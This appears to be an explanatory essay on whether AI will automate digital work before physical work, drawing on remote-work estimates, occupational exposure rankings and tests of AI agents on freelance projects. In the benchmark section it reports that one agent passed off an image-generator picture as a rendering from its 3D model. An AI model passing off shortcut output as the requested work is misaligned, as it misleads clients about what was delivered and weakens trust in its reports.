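# The order in which automation reaches digital and physical work, and what it means for human leverage

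## Why might AI automate digital work before physical work?

For two centuries, automation mostly took over manual or clerical work, and jobs that called for judgement, writing or invention looked safest. Artificial intelligence (AI) may reverse that order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has observed that AI systems now write prose and computer code, while general-purpose robots have lagged behind.

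Digital work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. Physical work needs a body or a machine on the spot to move, handle, build, repair or care for something. In digital-first automation, machines take over most digital work before they take over most physical work. The interval is the period after AI can do most digital work and before machines do most physical work.

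During the interval, the economy would still need people, though for a narrower range of things than today. What they could ask for in return would depend on their leverage, which is their ability to obtain or defend good terms because others would lose something without their cooperation. Some of that leverage shows up in pay. Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that workers receive roughly 60% of the value produced in industrialised economies, a portion of national income that economists call the labour share. People would also need oversight capacity, the ability to check and understand what AI systems do and to correct or stop it in time.

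### One job, two kinds of work

Few jobs are wholly digital or wholly physical. A task is one activity within a job, and an occupation is a category of jobs made up of many tasks. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, is the standard American inventory of both. According to its online overview, it has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements.

O*NET OnLine's *Electricians* page lists 21 tasks. Some are digital or nearly so, like drawing up cost estimates, keeping records, ordering supplies, and planning a wiring layout from the job specification and the local code. Others are physical, such as pulling cable through conduit, working from ladders and roofs, or digging trenches. Diagnosing a fault involves both kinds of work, because the electrician reasons about readings that somebody first has to take with test equipment at the panel. In the survey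 behind the page, 96% of respondents said the job keeps their hands busy continually or almost continually, and 93% said it was not automated at all. An AI that took over the estimates, records and ordering would save an electrician some hours a week, but someone would still have to pull the cable.

The example also shows the difference between cognitive, remote-doable and exposed work, which people often confuse. Finding the fault is cognitive work, but it is not remote-doable because nobody can do all of it from home. Remote-doable tasks are the usual measurable proxy for digital work, and Epoch AI estimates that they make up about a third of US job tasks. Work is exposed if AI can do it or speed it up. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts occupations into four levels of exposure, and two of its five sources are based on whether a language model, a program trained on text, could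 at least halve the time a task takes. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) states that exposure does not imply job loss or any particular probability of automation. Teaching, for example, is largely cognitive and mostly not remote-doable, because it usually happens in a room with pupils, but it is exposed wherever AI can draft the lesson plan.

### When manual and clerical work went first

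In many pre-industrial societies, farming made up most of the economy. Machines changed that, and agriculture now accounts for 1–2% of US output, according to Epoch AI. Early factories then displaced skilled craftsmen. Autor and Thompson cite the handloom weavers and frame knitters, whose small workshops disappeared quickly after 1815. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) report that two men in a workshop spent 118 man-hours making a plough with hammers, chisels and axes, while a factory with 52 workers and steam power needed 3.75. Each factory worker did a small part of the job, which took far less skill.

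Computers added office work to the list. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can carry it out by following explicit rules. Using US data for 1960 to 1998, they found that labour spent on routine tasks, both manual and clerical, began to fall in the 1970s, and that the shift was concentrated in industries that were computerising fast. Bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators lost part of their work this way. Their model of production is short:

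$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ routine labour, $L_N$ non-routine labour, $C$ computer power and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1. The model adds computer power to routine labour as if the two were interchangeable, so the price of computing sets the pay for routine work. Non-routine labour multiplies the result, so cheaper computing makes non-routine labour more valuable. The model leaves out non-routine manual work, such as driving through city traffic, on the view that computers would neither replace nor help it much.

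Occupations that lost tasks to software sometimes gained jobs. Autor and Thompson report that over roughly four decades, employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%, as software took over their simpler tasks and left the difficult reconciliations. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder tracking and pricing, which let more people do the job. Their employment rose by 175% and their wages fell by 13%.

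The best-known estimate of how industrial robots affect jobs and wages comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). It defines these robots as reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without a human operator. The paper compares US commuting zones, the local areas within which people live and work, by the share of each zone's jobs that were in industries where robots were spreading. To filter out purely American causes, it measures that spread by uptake in European countries that were ahead of the United States. One more robot per thousand workers, about the increase between 1993 and 2007, lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and its wages by 0.77%. The national effect is smaller, at 0.2 points, 3.3 jobs per robot and 0.42%, because other regions gain from cheaper goods and from the profits.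 The national figures depend on a model of trade between zones, so they are further from the raw data than the local ones. MIT Sloan put the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. The losses fell mainly on routine manual and assembly work. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that Graetz and Michaels, who compared industries across countries, found that robots raised wages but also reduced jobs for low-skilled workers.

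Forecasters in the 2010s extended this pattern. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical classifier to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 from nine O*NET ratings, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They put 47% of US employment at high risk, meaning a probability above 0.7. They expected transport, production and office support jobs to be automated first, and management, science, education and the arts to be fairly safe. Risk was highest where wages and schooling were lowest. Low-risk occupations averaged 51 for originality and 22 for manual dexterity, compared with 32 and 36 for high-risk ones. In this forecast, originality protected a job but manual dexterity mostly did not, although Frey and Osborne expected awkward spaces and irregular objects to slow the automation of repair work.

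*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking with scores that Microsoft researchers derived from people's use of the Copilot assistant. Writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service are among the most susceptible occupations by the newer scores, though Frey and Osborne had rated many of them fairly safe. Occupations with high Copilot-based scores still gained jobs and pay overall between 2019 and 2024, which suggests that AI changed which work was exposed before it had much effect on employment.

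### Why the order turned round

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* attributes much of the error in earlier forecasts to the assumption that programmers would have to plan explicitly for every contingency to computerise a task. People cannot put much of what they do well into rules, a difficulty that economists call Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Modern AI gets round this by learning from examples, so what it can learn depends less on whether anyone can write down the rules and more on how hard the skill is to acquire and how many examples exist.

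Moravec's paradox is the classic observation about which skills are hard to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because humans are not yet very good at it.

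Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a version of the argument that he calls speculative. The human genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution cannot have written skills into the brain directly. It could, however, design the brain's architecture, training method and instincts. Leading AI systems already match or exceed the brain in computing power and learn from far more data than any person encounters in a lifetime. Where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms, and evolution would have refined those most for skills that are both ancient and vital to survival. Those skills include seeing and moving, but not mathematics, programming or running large companies.

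Erdil adds that we can spot such skills by how little people differ in them. Strong natural selection leaves only small differences between people, who take this as a sign that the task is easy. Research ability varies enormously, so research looks hard. He therefore expects AI to take over research, software and much writing before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs require little dexterity, and Erdil does not count them among the occupations that resist automation.

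The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither group interesting, and once those tasks are left out, the rest are bound to show a negative relation between human and machine difficulty. This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law, but it weakens the case for digital-first automation much less, because the other reasons for expecting that order do not depend on evolution.

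One reason is that AI has more examples of digital work to learn from. People had written vast quantities of text and code before anyone trained a language model on it. A record of a robot's movements does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, and a useful record has to combine what the machine sensed, what it did, what it touched and what went wrong. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, attributes the shortage to the cost of hardware, human operators and time. The operators, who often steer the robot remotely, also hesitate and make mistakes, which end up in the recordings. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled collection of robot data, holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens (the small units into which models divide their data) as the text collections used to train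 large language models.

Software is also easier to copy than robots. Once a program can do a task, its owner can run more copies wherever there is spare computing power, and Epoch AI considers a scenario with tens of billions of digital workers in data centres. Somebody has to build, deliver and set up each additional robot. For industrial robots, about two-thirds of the cost goes on local specialists who install, program and maintain the equipment, according to figures that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite. Even a model shared between robots still needs adapting before it works on a particular one, which is the subject of *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026).

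Finally, physical mistakes tend to do more damage than digital ones. A program can produce a thousand faulty drafts and discard them with almost no harm, whereas a robot that learned wiring by trial and error in occupied houses would start fires. The direct evidence is thin, but 73% of respondents in the electricians' survey face hazardous conditions every day, and 69% report very high responsibility for other people's health and safety. The difference is one of degree, since some digital mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account, can also be hard to undo.

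### Could the same AI operate the robots?

The strongest objection to the idea that AI will automate digital work first is that the definition of digital work includes controlling machines remotely. Someone who steers a robot arm from another city through a screen and a network connection is doing digital work, so an AI that could do all digital work could steer the arm as well as that person does. Automation of physical work would then begin soon after. Such an AI could also do much of the work of designing robots and writing their control software, which is largely digital too.

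The AI that automates digital work might also overcome the shortage of robot training data. Ajoundani (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, argues that abundant recordings of human movement already exist as video and motion data. Robots cannot use most of them because the recordings do not specify which motor commands would reproduce the action on a given machine, or whether the attempt succeeded. Ajoundani proposes automatic labelling, translation of human motion into robot motion, better physical modelling and ways to infer success from video. These are mostly software problems, which AI is good at solving.

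Machines have suddenly improved before at tasks that were thought to be hard for them. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until around 2012, when performance at recognising objects rose sharply. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s but needed graphics chips to run them. Similarly, Frey and Osborne recall that in 2004 Levy and Murnane, two of the economists behind the study of routine tasks, judged a left turn against oncoming traffic too complicated to reduce to rules; six years later Google announced self-driving cars. Broady and colleagues allow that robots could improve faster still if training larger models on more data works for them as it did for language.

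However, *Teach and Grow* argues that knowledge from text and images does not automatically include how a robot's own body is laid out or what will happen when it pushes on something. Matching the performance of remotely steered robots is also a modest standard, because their human operators often fumble. Even after a laboratory breakthrough, machines would take time to reach every building site. Google's cars, now Waymo's, had been on public roads for more than 15 years before many people noticed that the technology had arrived, and electric power took about 40 years to replace steam in factories.

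The doubt weakens some of the reasons for a long interval much more than others. An AI that could do all digital work might well solve the control problem and much of the data problem, and better software would improve every suitable robot already in service. But the AI would not by itself produce or install the millions of additional machines that physical work would require. If the doubters are right about control, the length of the interval would depend mainly on how fast factories can build robots and customers can put them to use.

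## How much work can be done through a computer?

The best-known estimate of how much work is digital dates from the spring of 2020, when governments were closing workplaces to slow COVID-19 and economists wanted to know how many people could keep working from home. The estimate was not about AI, and home working is an imperfect proxy for digital work.

### From survey answers to 37% of jobs

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used two O*NET questionnaires. One covers working conditions, such as how often people work outdoors, and the other covers how important various general activities are to the job. A typical occupation had about 25 respondents per question. Neither questionnaire covers whether the job could be done at home, so the two economists ruled out any occupation whose answers met at least one of 15 criteria.

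Seven of these concern working conditions. An occupation failed if its average respondent

- used email less than once a month,
- dealt with violent people at least weekly,
- faced disease or infection at least weekly,
- suffered minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least weekly,
- spent most of the time walking or running, or
- spent most of the time in protective or safety equipment.

An occupation also failed if most respondents worked outdoors every day. Under the other eight conditions, it failed if respondents rated any of these activities as very important: general physical activity, handling objects, controlling machines, operating vehicles, working directly with the public, inspecting equipment or structures, repairing mechanical equipment, or repairing electronic equipment.

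Dingel and Neiman classified an occupation as one that people could do entirely at home if it met none of the 15 conditions. Using official employment counts for 2018, they calculated that these occupations made up 37% of US jobs. The same jobs account for 46% of wages, assuming that people in every occupation work the same hours.

Some conditions exclude far more jobs than others. Wearing protective equipment rules out 39% of jobs and walking or running 29%, while dealing with violent people rules out about 1%. Most excluded jobs are ruled out by several conditions. Only 14% of employment is in occupations ruled out by a single condition, and for more than half of that (8.6% of all employment), the condition is working directly with the public. This is probably the weakest of the 15 reasons to exclude a job, since people can serve the public by telephone. Without it, the share of jobs that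 can be done remotely would rise to about 46%.

Dingel and Neiman also scored every occupation as 0, 0.5 or 1 by their own judgement, and agreed with each other about 85% of the time. In the first version of their paper, these scores give 32% of jobs and 42% of wages. These totals are close to those from the survey rules, but the two methods differ on some occupations. For example, the survey rules exclude travel agents, fundraisers and telephone operators, but include childcare workers, couriers and ushers.

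Dingel and Neiman call 37% an upper bound because their rules exclude jobs only for things that clearly prevent working from home, and ignore much that would make it difficult. Teachers are the largest group this affects. The rules count 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible when schools were teaching online, and reclassifying them would cut the total by about six percentage points. But the travel agents show that the rules also exclude some people who can work from home, so 37% is not a strict upper bound.

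### Did people in those jobs work from home?

Before the pandemic, most employees whose jobs could be done remotely did not telework. Researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics used the same rules to classify the occupations of 10,071 employees who had answered questions about home working in 2017–18. They counted people as teleworkers if they worked entirely at home on some days and were paid for at least some of those hours. About 25% of employees in occupations that could be done remotely teleworked, compared with about 4% in other occupations.

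The 4% supports the method less strongly than the researchers thought. They read it as an error rate, but only about 13% of the whole sample teleworked, so any list of supposedly impossible jobs would have had a fairly low rate. The contrast between 25% and 4% is better evidence. The rules were also less accurate for office jobs. About 14% of employees in management, business and financial occupations marked as impossible to do at home worked from home anyway.

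The pandemic was a better test, since many people who could work from home then had to. A survey by Bick, Blandin and Mertens, which Dingel and Neiman cite, found that 35% of American respondents worked entirely from home in May 2020, and that industries predicted to have a high share of home workers tended to have one. British firms reported that 37% of their employees were working from home in April and May. Across 26 European Union countries, the share of people who started working from home closely matched the prediction.

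*Work from Home Before and After the COVID-19 Outbreak* describes the pandemic rise in remote work as persistent and argues that the change may be permanent in some occupations. Nestoriak and Oh (2025) note that telework fell as offices reopened but did not immediately return to its earlier level.

### Counting tasks instead of jobs

Classifying whole occupations as remote or not misses the digital tasks within physical jobs, so Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in O*NET by whether it can be done remotely. It labelled about 34% of tasks as remote-doable. But only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled this way, and only 18% had all of their top three.

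An electrician's job shows what each of these figures counts. Suppose four of the job's 21 tasks, the paperwork and planning, can be done remotely. Those four count toward Barnett's 34%. But at least one of an electrician's five most important tasks surely requires physical work, so the occupation adds nothing to the 13%. It also fails Dingel and Neiman's test, so electricians' jobs don't count toward the 37%, nor their wages toward the 46%.

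| Estimate | What it counts | What electricians add | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (Epoch AI) | Tasks | 4 of 21 tasks | How many activities could software take over? |
| 13% (Epoch AI) | Occupations with five remote-doable top tasks | Nothing | Which occupations could disappear almost whole? |
| 37% (Dingel and Neiman) | Jobs | Nothing | How many people have jobs that never require them on the spot? |
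| 46% (Dingel and Neiman) | Wages | Nothing | How much pay goes to those jobs? |

Digital tasks are partly clustered by occupation. If the 34% of tasks that can be done remotely were scattered at random, the chance that an occupation's top five tasks all qualified would be $0.34^5$, or about 0.5%, and for the top three it would be $0.34^3$, or about 4%. If every occupation were either wholly digital or wholly physical, both figures would be about 34%. The actual figures are 13% for the top five and 18% for the top three.

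These figures also allow a rough estimate of where the digital work is. If the 13% of occupations are entirely digital and all occupations have the same number of tasks, those occupations would account for 13 of the 34 percentage points. The other 21 points, around three-fifths of all remote-doable tasks, would be in occupations that also need someone on site, and would make up about a quarter of the tasks in those occupations. On these assumptions, an AI that took over every digital task would shrink many jobs but eliminate relatively few.

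Dingel and Neiman find 37% where Barnett finds 13%. Barnett suggests that the difference arises because the pandemic temporarily lowered the standard for adequate remote service. That is probably part of the reason, but the two estimates also use different tests. Dingel and Neiman require only that nothing about an occupation rules out home working, while Barnett requires each of the main tasks to pass. The units differ too. The 37% is a share of jobs, not of occupations as Barnett describes it, so the millions of teachers count for far more than the workers in a small occupation.

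### How far to trust the labels

The lower pandemic standard is a serious problem for predicting automation. Schools can cope with a term of video teaching, but parents would not necessarily accept it permanently. Dingel and Neiman's rules classify preschool teaching as work that can be done entirely from home, although four-year-olds taught by video still need an adult in the room with them. The total without teachers, about 31% of jobs, is arguably safer for forecasting what AI might take over. Excluding all teachers goes somewhat too far, though, because teaching adults online doesn't raise the same problems.

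Barnett used a language model to label tasks and checked only a small random selection of the labels by hand. A fuller check of a similar exercise is reassuring, since it found that a model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, at least on a narrow question. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used a later model, GPT-5, to label 18,796 O*NET tasks by whether they required touching or moving objects or people. Two human annotators then labelled 200 of the tasks. GPT-5 matched one annotator on 183 and the other on 184, and the two annotators matched each other on 181.

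The wording of the question makes a much bigger difference. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, also uses GPT-4o to label tasks as digital or not. It weights each task by frequency, importance and relevance, and counts an occupation as digital if more than 60% of its weighted tasks are digital. Registered nurses and pharmacists meet that threshold, but under Dingel and Neiman's rules, only 5% of jobs among healthcare practitioners and technicians can be done from home.

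OpenAI counts a task as knowledge work if it involves no physical or manual labour, so a conversation at a patient's bedside qualifies. *GDPval* checks its labels against older scores for the content of jobs and finds that digital occupations rank high on non-routine cognitive work and low on manual work. This is good evidence that the labels identify cognitive work, but cognitive work can't always be done remotely.

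Two other studies filtered the same database for tasks that AI might affect. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used GPT-4o to select occupations that mainly involve computers and tasks that people can complete on one. The model excluded some nursing and education jobs, so the researchers exempted 427 occupations by hand, which left 10,131 tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) applied similar criteria without the exemptions, also required that people do the task more than once a month, and kept 2,131. Neither number estimates how much work is digital, but the nearly fivefold difference between them shows that the count depends heavily on the filter.

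Estimates for whole fields of work also differ. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label tasks as digital or physical and weighted the results by employment. It puts the digital share at 88% in management, 71% in architecture and engineering, and 70% in legal work. Dingel and Neiman's shares of jobs that can be done remotely are 87%, 61% and 97%. The two estimates are nearly the same for management but 27 percentage points apart for legal work, perhaps because a lawyer's job can count as remote even if the model labels some of its tasks as physical.

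Workers' own estimates can look much lower. Dingel and Neiman cite a finding by Mas and Pallais that the median worker thought only 6% of their job could feasibly be done from home. This is compatible with an average of around a third if more than half of workers can do almost nothing from home and a large minority can do nearly everything. Answers may also have changed once people had tried working from home. *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) cites a survey of American and British workers from late March 2020 in which the share of tasks they could do from home ranged from around 20% to 70%, depending on occupation.

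A harder problem is that counting tasks treats them as separable. Barnett defends the method by arguing that automation rarely makes an occupation obsolete all at once, but gradually extends the set of tasks that machines can perform. That is what happened to accounting and inventory clerks. But the electrician who orders supplies knows what to order because they have seen the site. An AI could place the order only if somebody told or showed it what was behind the wall. To that extent, the 34% overstates what AI could do without a person on site. Firms might reorganise the work so that one electrician with a camera gathers the information and software handles the paperwork for a whole crew. The estimates here don't show how often that would be profitable.

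All of these measures also assume present technology. Dingel and Neiman remark that nobody can do a textile factory job from home with current production methods, and remotely operated machines could change that. So far, however, computers have changed how people communicate at work much faster than they have removed the need to be there. Langemeier and Tito (2021), in *The Ability to Work Remotely*, recalculated the Dingel–Neiman measure for 2003 to 2020 and found it roughly constant. A second measure, which counts occupations with heavy use of email, telephone and memos, rose by more than 40 percentage points over the same years, to almost 50% of employment.

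### Whose work is digital?

If the 37% of jobs that can be done remotely earn 46% of wages, they pay about 45% more on average than jobs that must be done in person. Langemeier and Tito found a similar gap in hourly pay, of about 40%, but it shrank to about 10% when they compared workers with similar education, age and other characteristics in the same industry, state and year. Most of the gap therefore reflects who holds these jobs and the industries and places they work in. Health care is an exception, because its remote-doable jobs are 25% of the total and earn 24% of the wages, so they pay no more on average than the sector's other jobs.

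The share of employees in occupations that can be done remotely varies most by education. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics sample, it was 68% for those with at least a bachelor's degree, 25% for those with only a high-school diploma and 11% for those without one. It also varied by race and ethnicity, from 49% for non-Hispanic white employees to 40% for Black employees and 29% for Hispanic employees. Only 24% of employees under 25 held such jobs, which may be because many young people start out in shops and restaurants.

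The difference between the sexes is smaller, with 48% of women and 40% of men in remote-doable occupations. This runs against the usual picture of automation as a threat to men in factories. Among workers in these occupations, however, women were less likely than men to have worked from home (22% compared with 28%). Office and administrative support may be part of the reason. It employs many women, and 59% of its employees were in remote-doable occupations, but only about a tenth of those teleworked. Langemeier and Tito, using a different survey, found the sexes fairly close.

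The share of jobs that people could do from home also varies by place. Dingel and Neiman put it at 51% in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and 28% in Cape Coral and Fort Myers, Florida. The differences between countries are larger. The share exceeds 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom but is below 25% in Mexico and Turkey. In countries with less than a third of US income per head, it may be only half the US share.

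Even those figures are probably too high for poorer countries, because they assume an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere as in America. Saltiel, whose work Dingel and Neiman discuss, used surveys of workers in ten developing economies and found shares of 5% to 23%. For Ghana, the survey-based estimate was roughly 5%, compared with 14% under the American rules. For Laos, it was 9%, compared with 21%. *The distributional consequences of social distancing on poverty and labour income inequality* reports the same bias for Latin America and the Caribbean. Actual rates of working from home there in 2020 were modest: 22% in Chile in April, 12% among urban respondents in Peru in June, and 11% among urban workers in Costa Rica in the second quarter.

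Home working and digital work also differ most clearly in poor countries. Gottlieb, Grobovsek and Poschke pointed out that a family can keep running a small farm while obeying a stay-at-home order. If farming counts as home-based work, the share of work that can be done from home rises substantially in some poor economies, but none of the additional work is digital.

A national percentage can also understate how much countries that export office services, such as India and the Philippines, could lose if automation reaches digital work first. Occupational data record what people do, not where their customers are. Such a country may have few digital jobs by American standards, yet its call centres and software firms may earn much of its foreign income. These firms already deliver their work online, so a client abroad could switch to AI without closing an office or dismissing any of its own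 staff.

### How far digital-first automation could reach

The estimates for the United States support a range of roughly 30% to 50% of jobs. The low end comes from leaving out teachers or relying on Dingel and Neiman's own judgement, and the high end from counting every occupation that makes heavy use of email, telephone and memos. Part of the spread is statistical, since the Dingel–Neiman rules give 37%, 41%, 42% or 44% depending on which employment data are used as weights. *Who and how many can work from home?*, an independent study of Norway, had online workers rate task descriptions and estimated the share at 38% of jobs, with bounds of 24% and 51%.

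The best single estimate is that about a third of tasks can be done through a computer. Measured by wages, the share is 42% to 46%. It is closer to 13% if we count only occupations that AI could take over almost entirely. In much of the developing world, probably between 5% and 25% of jobs can be done through a computer. Even if AI took over all digital work, at least half of American jobs, and a larger majority in poorer countries, would still need someone to be physically present.

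## How much of that digital work can AI do, and how much has it taken over?

If people can do a task through a computer, software might be able to do it instead. But the list of such tasks has changed little since 2015, when software could do few of them. Researchers measure AI's progress since then by comparing its abilities with the content of jobs, giving it paid work and judging the results, or looking for its effects on employment and pay. Comparisons with job content give the largest estimates. The effects on employment are still small outside a few groups.

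### Ranking occupations by exposure

The four exposure categories that BLS published in August 2026 (low, moderate, high and very high) cover 831 occupations. BLS combined five existing sources to create them and made no new measurements. Three of the sources are theoretical, and two draw on records of what people use AI for.

The oldest theoretical source, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, uses data from 2020. They asked online survey workers whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Human experts and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. Some tasks qualify only if someone builds extra software around the language model, so the researchers published one score that leaves those tasks out, one that counts them in full and one that gives them half weight.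 Each occupation therefore has six scores, three from human ratings and three from GPT-4 ratings, and BLS takes the median of the six ranks. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the half-weight version of the same method, with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the rater.

The usage-based sources match real requests to the work that jobs involve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses conversations with Claude and requests that other software sends to it. It counts only use for work, and gives more weight to tasks that people tend to hand over than to tasks they do with Claude's help. Tomlinson and colleagues did a similar analysis of Microsoft's Copilot that also accounted for how often the assistant succeeded. Neither source shows who made the request, so if a shopkeeper asks Claude to draft a lease, the score for lawyers can go up although no lawyer was involved.

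Because the five sources use different scales, BLS converts every score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower in the same source. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 and usage ranks of 0.60 and 0.90 has medians of 0.80 and 0.75. A clustering algorithm then divides the 831 occupations into the four categories by grouping those with similar pairs of medians. About 5% of the ranks were missing, and BLS estimated them from the other sources and from similar occupations.

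The categories come from ranking occupations, so they don't show how useful AI is in absolute terms. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, none would change category, and BLS warns that the labels only compare occupations with each other. The theoretical scores also assume AI no better than what existed in mid-2023, and most of the sources leave out images and video. The usage data are newer but only partly solve the problem, because Anthropic's measure counts a task only if the 2023 ratings already marked it as one that AI could speed up. Tasks that AI has learned to do since then aren't counted.

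All five sources also treat a job as a set of independent parts, but an electrician, for example, has to see the site before ordering supplies. The categories are useful for comparing web developers with plumbers but are a poor guide to how much of either job AI could do in late 2026.

### Where exposure and remote work disagree

Jobs that are exposed to AI can usually be done remotely too. TechInformed reports that BLS rates 206 occupations as very highly exposed, including web developers and customer service representatives. Plumbers come near the bottom of several exposure rankings, according to *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

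Karpathy's *US Job Market Visualizer*, an informal tool, offers a finer scale. It uses a language model to score occupations from 0 to 10, giving the model sample occupations for each level. Under its instructions, any job that people can do entirely from a home office scores at least 7, so the scores are bound to agree somewhat with whether a job can be done remotely. The scores in the table are the ones Karpathy assigned to the sample occupations, so they reflect one person's judgement.

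| Occupation | Can people do it from home? | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Web developer | Yes | Very high (BLS) |
| Customer service representative | Mostly, by telephone or chat | Very high (BLS) |
| Data entry clerk | Yes | 10 (Karpathy) |
| Teacher | Yes under Dingel and Neiman's rules, but badly with small children | 6–7 (Karpathy) |
| Registered nurse | Rarely | 4–5 (Karpathy) |
| Electrician | No | 2–3 (Karpathy) |

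Nurses and teachers fit the pattern least well. Hardly any nursing can be done remotely, but the job is moderately exposed because AI can help nurses keep records and interpret results. Teaching counts as home-based work under the pandemic rules, yet Karpathy rates it as less exposed than software development because it depends partly on being with people. Telephone operators are also an exception. Dingel and Neiman's survey rules exclude them from home working, but BLS projects that their numbers will fall by nearly 28% by 2035 as companies switch to automated phone systems.

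*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US working hours. That figure includes both nonphysical work, done by machines the report calls "agents", and physical work, done by machines it calls "robots". The report also says adoption may take decades.

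Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) puts the share of working time exposed to language models or robots at about 80%. Robots can do tasks that make up 34% of working hours, mostly in limited settings, so language models must account for at least about 46%. The 34% is three-quarters of physical work, so physical tasks take up about 45% of working time and everything else about 55%. If robots and language models overlap little, language models could do or speed up roughly five-sixths of nonphysical work. That is far more than the third of tasks that people can do from home, probably because nonphysical work includes a lot of talking to people in person. The 80% is probably higher than McKinsey's 57% partly because exposure usually includes tasks that AI only speeds up.

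### Tests on paid work

Exposure scores depend on someone's judgement of what AI should be able to do. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* instead tests AI on real freelance projects. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio production, data analysis and web applications. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and were paid a median of $200; the averages were 29 hours and $633.

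Every project has a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. An agent, here meaning an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a long task, gets the brief and the files. Three trained reviewers then compare its result with the professional's. The agent succeeds if at least two of them think its result satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

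The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses one project to show why reviewers have to open the files. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen.

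When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about double the score of Claude Opus 4.8. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early improvement came from giving the AI more resources. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and take up to 24 hours, with more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise its drafts. This seems fair, since a firm that wanted the work done would provide the same, but it makes the AI more expensive. If Fable 5 had always spent its full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 ($150 divided by 0.158, the share of results that were acceptable),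 about 50% more than the average freelancer's fee. The true figure was lower, because the testers set the limit high enough for most projects to finish below it, but a client would also have had to check which results were acceptable.

AI cannot yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it passed about as much of the older models' work as human reviewers did. But it passed far too much of the newer models' work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while they accepted 8.3%. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, but a firm that relied on it would pay for a lot of bad work.

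How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. Models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

AI looks better on OpenAI's GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. For GDPval, experts compare AI's answers with professionals' work on tasks from occupations that GDPval labels as digital. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that the best systems in 2025 matched or beat up to 47% of professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded on only 3.75% of projects.

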